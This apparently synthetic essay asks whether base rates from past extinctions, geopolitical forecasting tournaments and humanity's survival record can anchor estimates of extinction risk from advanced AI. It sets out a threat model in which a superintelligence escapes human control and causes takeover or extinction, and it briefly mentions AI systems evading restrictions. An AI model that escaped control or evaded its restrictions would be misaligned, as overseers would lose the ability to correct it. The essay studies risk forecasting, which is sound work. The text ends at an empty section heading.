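# Can past extinctions or geopolitical events anchor forecasts of risk from advanced AI?

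## Reference classes, base rates and the problem of choosing between them

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among a set of past cases, and the set is the reference class. An insurer who prices a life policy starts from the death rate among similar customers. People who forecast wars and elections often start the same way, and measurements of their accuracy show that base rates help. The method is harder to apply to the risk from advanced artificial intelligence, because the feared event has never happened. Some researchers think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, could escape human control and cause human extinction. Nobody has built one, so there are no past cases to count. People have proposed substitutes, such as species that humans drove extinct, states that fell to conquest or coup, and earlier inventions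 that looked dangerous. They disagree about whether any of these is similar enough to supply a starting number, and much of the disagreement is an old one about base rates in general.

### From a frequency to a probability

Logicians call the step from past cases to a new one a statistical syllogism. If 90% of the cases in a class had some feature, and the new case belongs to that class, then the probability that the new case has the feature is 90%. But the new case also belongs to many other classes. John Venn's example in *The Logic of Chance* (1876) is the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of Englishmen aged fifty and the class of consumptives, which have different survival rates.

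Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named this the reference class problem, advised forecasters in 1949 to take the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. That advice does not always settle the choice. Suppose a commuter wants the probability that the 8:05 train will be late on a snowy morning. Over the past year, the 8:05 was late on 25 of its 250 runs, or 10%. On the two days when it snowed, 16 of the 40 trains on the line were late, or 40%. Both classes are reasonable and neither contains the other. The class that combines them, the 8:05 in snow, has one late train out of two, which is too few for reliable statistics.

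The 250 runs in the broad class put the rate between about 6% and 14%, but nearly all of them took place in good weather. The forty snowy trains resemble tomorrow's train in the respect that probably matters most, but they all ran on the same two days, so they are closer to two observations than to forty. The class that matches tomorrow's train most closely has almost no data. Adding more details, such as a Monday or a new driver, would soon leave a class with no members except tomorrow's train.

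Someone who makes many forecasts can partly avoid the problem of choosing a reference class. If two ways of grouping customers give an insurer different death rates for thousands of people, the insurer can see from later deaths which grouping was wrong. A forecaster with a single case can't make this check, or can make it only when it is too late.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who do not define probability as frequency. On the classical view, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and someone has to decide what counts as a case. If a probability is the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis, it varies with the evidence and the language chosen to describe it. If it is a physical tendency, it varies with the description of the set-up. A subjectivist, for whom a probability is a person's degree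 of belief, can avoid the problem by permitting any consistent set of beliefs, but that gives no guidance on what to believe. A subjectivist who also requires beliefs to fit known frequencies must again choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The train's chance of being late is 10% given that it is the 8:05 and 40% given snow, and the two figures do not conflict. This seems right, but the commuter still has to choose which figure to use in deciding when to leave the house. Similarly, AI risk forecasters who call a number a "prior", the probability held before considering the specific evidence, still have to defend the reference class it came from.

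### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox, who minutes earlier had written down an estimate of about two years, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook.

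Fox based his first estimate on the inside view, which forecasts from the details and causes of the case at hand, and his second on the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases. Kahneman calls the near-perfect match between the second forecast and the outcome a fluke, and says it should not count as evidence for the method. His argument for the outside view is that large projects can fail in many ways, each too unlikely for a planner to foresee, and the record of past projects includes the effects of all of them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces over-optimistic forecasts to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

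Some problems, though, are close to unique. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the report that set out much of this approach, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished "singular" information about the case from "distributional" information about similar cases. They conceded that distributional information hardly exists for some questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and wrote that an expert then has to rely on singular information alone.

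They also offered a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated new products may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets can be compared, because overruns depend on how realistically people plan. Most reference classes proposed for AI risk similarly replace the question of what a superintelligence would do with another, such as how often a more capable group displaced a less capable one. There are data on the new question, but whether it still bears on the original one has to be argued separately for each reference class.

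### Reference class forecasting for construction projects

The most developed version of the outside view comes from large building projects, where planners have a long record of being wrong. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, cite a study of 44 urban rail projects whose construction costs overran by 45% on average. They set out reference class forecasting in five steps, which follow Kahneman and Tversky:

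1. Choose a reference class, broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in it, including the extremes.
3. Make an intuitive estimate of where the new project falls in that distribution.
4. Assess how reliable such estimates are, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further the lower the correlation.

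In Kahneman and Tversky's worked example, a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, comparable railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. When there is no record of past forecasts, they suggest estimating the correlation by asking how often the expert could correctly say which of two cases will come out higher. If the expert would be right 80% of the time, the estimated correlation is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If the correlation is zero, the forecast is the class average, regardless of the expert's estimate.

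The first practical use came in 2004, on a proposed second tram line for Edinburgh. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism. Reviewers compared the scheme with 46 rail projects and put the cost at £357 million if the client would accept an even chance of going over budget, or £400 million to cut that chance to 20%. The £357 million figure added 40% to the base cost, the British government's standard uplift for rail at that level of risk. The equivalent uplift for roads was 15%, so a reviewer who classed the tram with road schemes would have estimated about £293 million. The choice of class would have changed the estimate by more than £60 million, even with dozens of finished projects available for comparison.

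The line that Edinburgh opened in 2014 cost roughly £628 million in 2004 prices, though it followed a somewhat different route, so the comparison is loose. The outside-view forecast was closer than the promoters' estimate but still far too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the outside view usually beats an equally skilled inside view, but they acknowledge that it may miss extreme outcomes that lie beyond all precedent. This limitation is minor for a cost forecast but major for AI risk, because human extinction is unprecedented by definition.

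### When the event has never happened

If an event occurred in none of the 20 trials in a reference class, its raw frequency is zero. But we shouldn't conclude that its probability is zero, because 20 trials without the event cannot show that it is impossible.

The oldest way to estimate the probability of an event that has not yet happened is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts with every possible rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then updates on what happened. After n trials without the event, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With n = 20, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule in modern terms as the average of the updated distribution under a uniform prior.

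Other priors give different estimates. Statisticians often use the Beta family. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works as if the forecaster had already seen *a* events and *b* non-events, so after *k* events in *n* trials the estimate is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. After no events in 20 trials, it gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

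Neither prior allows for the event being impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a fix that the biologist Haldane published in 1932. It assigns half the prior probability to the event being impossible and spreads the other half evenly over all rates. After twenty trials without the event, the probability that it is impossible rises from 1/2 to 21/22. Laplace's rule applies to the remaining 1/22, so the chance of the event on the next trial is 1/22 × 1/22 = 1/484, or about 0.2%, which is 22 times lower than Laplace's figure for the same data.

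A forecaster who would rather not choose a prior can ask which rates the record rules out. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the "rule of three", which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives, sets the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate at about 3/n. For 20 trials that is 15%, so a record of this length is compatible with a rate well above any of the estimates so far.

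Most questions about risk concern a long stretch of time, so a rate per period has to become a total. If the event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century, and a risk of 1% a year comes to 63%. This calculation treats the annual risk, f, as known. When f is a guess from a short record, each further period without an event is a reason to lower it, so the total risk is smaller. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the probability, under Laplace's and Haldane's priors, that no event occurs in a whole run of new trials, so the two calculations can be compared.

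| Prior, after 0 events in 20 trials | Next trial | Next 20 trials, rate held fixed | Next 20 trials, rate updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 4.5% | 61% | 49% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2.4% | 38% | 29% |
| Haldane, half on "impossible" | 0.2% | 4% | 2% |

With so few trials, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The formula also assumes that the hazard is constant, but the danger from a new technology may begin only when the technology arrives. If so, annual rates from earlier years don't describe it.

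### Adjusting the anchor

Kahneman says that the base rate should serve as the anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is particular to the case. The adjustment is easiest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 1/22 becomes 1 to 21. The forecaster estimates how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not, then multiplies the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 4 turns 1 to 21 into 4 to 21, a probability of 16%. The same evidence raises the Jeffreys anchor from 2.4% to 9% and the Haldane anchor from 0.2% to 0.8%.

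Odds also allow a better estimate for the train. Suppose 20% of all trains on the line run late, odds of 1 to 4. In snow the figure was 40%, odds of 2 to 3, so snow multiplies the odds by 8/3. Multiplying the 8:05's own odds of 1 to 9 by 8/3 gives 8 to 27, or a probability of 23%. This estimate uses both classes, but it assumes that snow affects the 8:05 as it affects other trains. Starting from the snowy-day class and then adjusting for snow would count the same evidence twice.

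One problem with anchors is that people tend to adjust too little from them, so a badly chosen base rate can distort a forecast. In a classic experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the wheel carried no information about the answer.

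The other is a matter of logic. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change the odds between them. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Karl Popper. One hypothesis is that all swans are white. The other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. If every observation is made in Raleigh, seeing more white swans will not favour either hypothesis. In the same way, a long record without an event cannot distinguish "this never happens" from "this never happens until some new condition holds". Superintelligence would be a new condition, which is one reason some writers hold that AI risk has no reference class.

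### Three stages

Extinction through loss of control over AI requires three things: someone builds a superintelligence, humans lose control of it, and the loss of control leads to extinction. The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(control lost, given built) × P(extinction, given control lost)

With purely illustrative figures, 50% × 20% × 30% = 3%. The second and third factors are conditional, and forecasters can easily misjudge them by forgetting this. The third is the probability of extinction if control has already been lost, however improbable that loss looks today. Errors also compound. If each figure could be anywhere from half to double the true value, the true product could be anywhere from 0.4% to 24%.

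Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over most of what humans now control, whether or not humans die out. It is the extreme form of the second stage. If every loss of control in the example amounted to takeover, the probability of takeover would be 10%, more than three times that of extinction. "Existential catastrophe", a common term in surveys, covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Two forecasters with the same views can therefore give very different numbers for "AI risk" if they were asked about different outcomes.

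Splitting the question into factors itself takes an inside view, but it makes reference classes easier to judge, because a class may be relevant to one factor and not to the others. The success rate of coups, for example, might bear on whether humans would keep control, but it has no bearing on whether anyone will build a superintelligence. It also helps little with the last factor, because populations normally survive coups.

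## Geopolitical forecasting, where base rates have a measured record

Testing whether base rates improve forecasts requires numerical forecasts that can be compared with what happened. Political commentary rarely provides them. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so hardly any outcome can prove it wrong. Vague wording can also mislead the people who act on it. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean better odds.

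### The IARPA tournaments

Much of the evidence on political forecasting comes from the US intelligence community. Its research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran four yearly forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to give probabilities for the answers to more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

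IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60% chance of staying in office until the end of the year, the forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if he stays and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if he does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

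The Brier score also shows how much a base rate alone improves a forecast. If a fraction p of the events in a class happen, a forecaster who answers p every time scores p(1 − p) on average, and one who always answers zero scores p. With p at 10%, those scores are 0.09 and 0.10. Doing better than 0.09 requires some ability to distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones.

The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. IARPA had considered it ambitious to beat the crowd's simple average by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. According to *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), the project passed the fourth-year target in its first year. It recruited thousands of volunteers, and each year it put the most accurate 2% in teams together and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters' forecasts of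 events 400 days away were about as accurate as other volunteers' forecasts of events 80 days away.

The project also trained its volunteers and developed an algorithm to combine their forecasts. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, because several people who each reach 75% from different evidence would be more confident if they pooled that evidence.

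With so many methods working at once, the project's victory is only weak evidence about base rates. Its training experiments are more informative.

### Teaching people to start from a base rate

Each year the project randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. The course covered reference classes, updating on new evidence, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock illustrates the outside view with a company merger. If 55% of mergers disappoint, the forecaster starts from 55% and adjusts.

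The trained volunteers were more accurate than the untrained ones in all four years, with Brier scores that were better by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. Each comparison covered 200 to 400 people who had answered more than thirty questions. The effect is large for an hour of teaching, since it had to last through a tournament of eight or nine months.

The evidence is weaker that base rates produced the gain. In the first year, the project instead taught another group about scenarios, including how to question their assumptions, look for the main causes and imagine the best and worst outcomes. That course had no step for finding a reference class, yet the group improved by 11%, about as much as the volunteers who had learned about base rates. Any instruction that made people estimate more carefully would probably have produced some of the benefit.

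In its fourth year, the project tested this more directly by asking trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles from the course they had used in explaining a forecast. When the researchers analysed all ten together, the use of reference classes was the only one associated with significantly better accuracy. Two were associated with worse accuracy. One was the post-mortem, probably because people tend to write post-mortems after a bad forecast. But forecasters reported their own use of the principles, and they may have misjudged it or ticked what they thought the organisers wanted to hear.

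### Reference classes in forecasters' own words

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues examined the reasons people wrote down for their forecasts instead of relying on tick boxes. Their main example comes from a later IARPA tournament, which asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster reasoned from Kim Jong Un's psychology, writing that he goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

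A forecaster could turn the second remark into a probability. The last such launch was in November 2017, so about five periods as long as the one in the question had passed without another. Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance at 1/7, or 14%. But that figure depends on where the count starts. North Korea had launched such missiles repeatedly during 2017, so counting from the beginning of that year would have given a much higher figure. North Korea fired only short-range missiles during the question period, but it tested a medium-range one on 2 October, two days after the question closed, which is a good reason not to judge either method by one case.

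The researchers needed a way to find reference classes in tens of thousands of short rationales. They took 100 questions and chose two rationales for each, one that used a reference class and one that did not. They then trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, to tell the two kinds apart by their wording. Words such as "year", "last", "average" and "between" were useful clues. The classifier scores each rationale by the estimated probability that it contains a reference class. These scores had a correlation of 0.52 with ratings by human readers, so they are a usable but rough measure.

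The researchers applied the classifier to two sets of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Sample | Correlation between reference-class score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 tournament, paid online workers | 485 people, 27,507 rationales | 0.18 |
| Good Judgment Project, four years | 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters | 0.32 |
| Fourth year of the project only | 1,048 yearly records | 0.33 |

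In the fourth year, the researchers could compare the classifier with the tick boxes. Forecasters' tick-box reports had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, less than half the classifier's figure, and only 0.29 with the classifier itself. People are apparently not very good at reporting whether they have used a reference class.

A correlation of 0.32 means that the scores account for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and 0.18 means about 3%. Even these figures may overstate what reference classes contribute. Longer rationales tended to get higher scores, and people who write more may be more careful in other ways, although the reference-class score predicted accuracy better than length did. The larger sample also mixes superforecasters and trained teams with untrained people who worked alone. Among rationales of equal length, training raised the score by only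 about 0.02, so reference classes probably don't explain most of the gain from training. The classifier also bases its scores on vocabulary, so it can't distinguish a well-chosen reference class from a bad one.

The training experiments and the text analysis together suggest that people who use base rates forecast political events somewhat better than people who don't, and that the base rates probably account for part of the difference.

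### An event that looked unique

Many of the tournament questions seemed to have no precedent. In 2015, when a new Greek government was in a standoff with the country's creditors, forecasters had to judge whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Mellers and colleagues mention a Greek exit among the cases where a probability has to express a belief because there is no frequency to report. Even so, the project trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of the case.

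Tetlock has used Greece to show how this can work. A Greek exit from the eurozone would belong to the very broad class of failed negotiations, the narrower class of states withdrawing from international agreements, and the still narrower class of forced currency conversions, such as Argentina's conversion of dollar deposits into pesos in 2002.

Each of these classes helps with a different part of the question. Failed negotiations are common enough to count, but talks can fail without any country changing its currency, so their frequency can be used to estimate the chance of a breakdown but not of an exit. Withdrawals from agreements give a sense of how rarely governments take such a step, though few of those agreements were as hard to leave as a currency. Forced conversions are closest to the feared event, but there are few of them, and the denominator is unclear because nobody has a list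 of the governments that came close to converting and did not.

Forecasters can combine the classes in a chain by multiplying their rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of comparable debt talks break down and 15% of breakdowns lead to an exit from the euro. The chance of an exit is then 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%. Greece's talks did break down in late June 2015. The government closed the banks and voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but Greece kept the euro. After the breakdown, a forecaster with these figures would have moved from 6% to 15%, while one who had treated a breakdown and an exit as the same event would have been almost certain of an exit.

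An event without an exact precedent can still have usable base rates if it consists of steps that do have precedents. The forecaster has to check that the chain includes every important step and that the rate for each step is conditional on the earlier steps. For example, debt talks that collapsed in a minor dispute may be a poor guide to talks that collapse while the banks are closed.

### Why the classes work in geopolitics

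The actors in Greece and North Korea were governments, which have bargained, threatened and tested weapons many times before, even if these cases were strange in some respects. A base rate from the past ten years is useful for forecasting the next three months mainly because the governments, armies and creditors involved change slowly.

The conditions behind a base rate are less likely to change over a short forecasting horizon. Most of the tournament questions looked between a month and a year ahead, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the 2019 tournament, the average question stayed open for 97 days.

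Short-horizon forecasts are also scored sooner, which helps forecasters discover that they have been using the wrong reference classes. Without that feedback, they can keep using a bad class indefinitely. In another session of the *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock suggested that about 50 questions in a year would give a person reasonable feedback.

Tetlock describes a forecaster who expected ethnic nationalism to break up many states and who, in 1992, predicted a war between Russia and Ukraine by 1997. The forecaster mentioned Russia's interest in Crimea and eastern Ukraine, and its use of oil and gas as weapons. Much of this happened in 2014, long after the deadline. The forecaster received a terrible score on the five-year question and deserved it under the rules, but it would have been a mistake to dismiss the warning because of that score. Short-range accuracy may be a poor guide to who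 understands slower developments.

Forecasts can be scored this way only if the question is clear. Tournament organisers use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. At the same event, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people kept asking him in what year computers would reach human-level intelligence. He refused to answer because the question was ill-formed, and Tetlock agreed that it failed the test. A question about whether a named system will reach a stated score on a stated benchmark by a certain date would pass.

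### Rare disasters fall outside the record

IARPA chose questions about events that its question writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. This was sensible for a competition, because questions that everyone gets right do not separate good forecasters from bad ones. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, gives an example of a question that would be too easy, which is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. But the rule also excluded improbable catastrophes, the events that matter most to anyone worried about extinction.

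Their article was a reply to Nassim Taleb, a writer and former trader known for his work on rare, extreme events. In 2022 Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" and said forecasting tournaments were the wrong tool for assessing extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers summarized the objection by saying that a 10% improvement in forecasts of next year's small change in global temperature is useless if the forecasters miss a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

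They answer that the tournaments were never meant to do this. They compare Taleb's complaint to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away. They also argue that Taleb needs probabilities himself. He accepts that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous, and deciding which to ignore takes at least a rough judgment of how likely they are. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology.

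This second argument holds only partly, because needing a probability does not make anyone good at estimating it. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers themselves expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly.

It would be hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster's very low probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. The probability that none of the disasters happens is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 37% if the second is. If none happens, the result therefore favours the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

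The Brier score makes the problem worse because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 1.00. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers recommend it for extreme risks. It penalizes overly low forecasts more heavily, but still only when a disaster occurs.

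### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce because someone has to collect them decades before they can be scored. Tetlock did this on a small scale, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the results after 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

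The researchers chose variables that move slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They also had to choose the reference class. Including Iceland and Fiji among possible nuclear powers would have made the base rate tiny, so they picked countries with a current or abandoned weapons programme, or with an obvious capacity to build a bomb. Over the two rounds they asked 42 questions about these countries, and five had a positive answer within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries in both rounds, the same five positives would have given a rate of just over 1%. Those five came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea counted in both rounds and India in one. Of the 40 questions about borders, nine had a positive answer, or 23%.

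The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with the scores from predicting the base rate in every case. The comparison unfairly favors the base rate, because the researchers calculated it from what later happened.

| Question and horizon | Base rate | Always forecasting the base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
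| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, experts clearly beat both the generalists and the base rate at 10 and 25 years. They gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The inside view added a great deal in this case, because no base rate could have picked out those three countries.

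Expertise made no measurable difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with longer horizons for these forecasts, with the Brier score rising by about 0.005 for each extra year, compared with 0.002 for forecasts about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues project from this trend that border forecasts made a little over 50 years ahead would be no better than answering 50% to every question. They suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession are less well understood.

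The study has weaknesses. Only four of the 1988 participants and eleven of those in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear weapons. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers admit that they favored the forecasters by asking fairly easy questions about a calm period. The study is still some of the little evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, and it shows that this ability depends on the subject.

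The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Of the events in the study, this is the closest to an unprecedented catastrophe.

| Horizon from 1997 | Generalists | Nuclear weapons experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 5% |
| 25 years | 18% | 11% |
| 50 years | 30% | 29% |
| 100 years | 42% | 40% |

The experts' figures are roughly consistent with a constant risk. A 5% chance per decade compounds to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% over a century, which matches their forecast for the century. The generalists' 13% per decade would compound to 75%, so they either expected the risk to decline or did not think about how it accumulates.

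Because no nuclear war occurred by 2022, the experts have the better (lower) score, 0.01 against the generalists' 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, so the ranking depends on a single outcome. The researchers note that nobody can tell whether the yearly risk over that period was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller.

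### How far superintelligence meets the conditions

The forecasting record in geopolitics depends on clear questions, many past cases, familiar kinds of actors, short horizons, prompt scoring and probabilities that are not close to zero. Forecasts about superintelligence meet some of these conditions, and how well they meet them differs across the three stages.

Whether someone will build a superintelligence is the question best suited to this kind of forecasting. Forecasters can replace it with precise questions about what AI systems will do by a given date. Many of those are settled within months, so repeated scoring can show who answers them well. Forecasters can also calculate base rates from many earlier inventions, though these may not resemble superintelligence closely enough. The long-range results for borders suggest that good scores on next year's systems would not prove that a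 forecaster can judge when, or whether, development will reach a superintelligence.

Loss of control meets fewer of the conditions. The closest historical cases, such as wars and coups, have humans on both sides, and a superintelligence would be a new kind of actor. Forecasters could break the question into smaller steps, as with Greece, and score their forecasts of incidents in which AI systems evade restrictions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers recommend using early warning signs this way for other large risks. But there are no past cases of the last step, from contained incidents to a lasting loss of control, whereas there were past cases for every step in the Greek forecast.

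Human extinction is easy to define but meets almost none of the other conditions. It has no past cases, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast. The tournament results are a reason to look for base rates at this stage too, but they provide no evidence about how accurate the resulting number would be.

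## Humanity's survival so far as a base rate for extinction

Humanity's survival so far does not show that its risk of extinction is zero. Some critics of AI risk forecasts argue that because humans have never gone extinct, the base rate of human extinction is zero and forecasts should start there. No evidence could then raise the forecast, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. The same reasoning would also give every living species a base rate of zero, and would have done so for the more than 99% of species that have since died out.

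The count of zero also depends on how severe an event must be to count. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year. The rate for events that kill everyone is almost certainly lower than the 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, that continuing this pattern would give, because at that rate humans would almost certainly have died out long ago. The length of the human record therefore gives a rough upper limit on the past extinction rate.

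### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. This survival record covers all natural hazards at once, including unknown ones, which might be missed by adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other listed hazards.

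They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The probability of surviving for t years is then

e^(−μt)

At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, μt is 200,000/14,000, or about 14.3, and the chance of surviving this long is less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, μt is 2.3 and the chance is about 10%. The researchers therefore consider a rate above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible and a rate above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. The rule of three works the same way but uses a 5% chance instead of 10%.

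The bound tightens in proportion to the length of the record, so it matters when the count starts.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Same rate, per century | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance | Same rate, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
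| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.2% |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

These rates are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. The 10% is the probability that humanity would have survived this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000. Estimating the probability that the true rate exceeds that figure also requires a prior. If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, that probability is also 10%. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate would arrive at a higher probability.

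The bound of 1 in 870,000 from the genus *Homo* applies to the risk of losing the whole lineage, which may be lower than the risk to a single species. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and *Homo* has lasted two million years even though all its species except ours have died out.

### Checks against other species and past disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the bound with several other kinds of evidence. One of the highest estimates of the extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) span a median of about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils, which implies a yearly extinction risk of very roughly one in a million. Mass extinctions are rarer, with 18 in the past 541 million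 years, or about one every 30 million years.

All these rates are well below 1 in 87,000. The mammal figure is slightly above the bound from the genus, which is another reason to treat that bound cautiously. But humans have a larger population, a wider range and a more varied diet than most mammals, all of which tend to protect a species from extinction.

Volcanoes are a harder case because, by one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years. That is far too often to fit the bound if each had a high chance of killing everyone. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, seems to have done much less damage than researchers once thought. People in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great ape populations show no sign of a crash at the time.

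### Only survivors can look back

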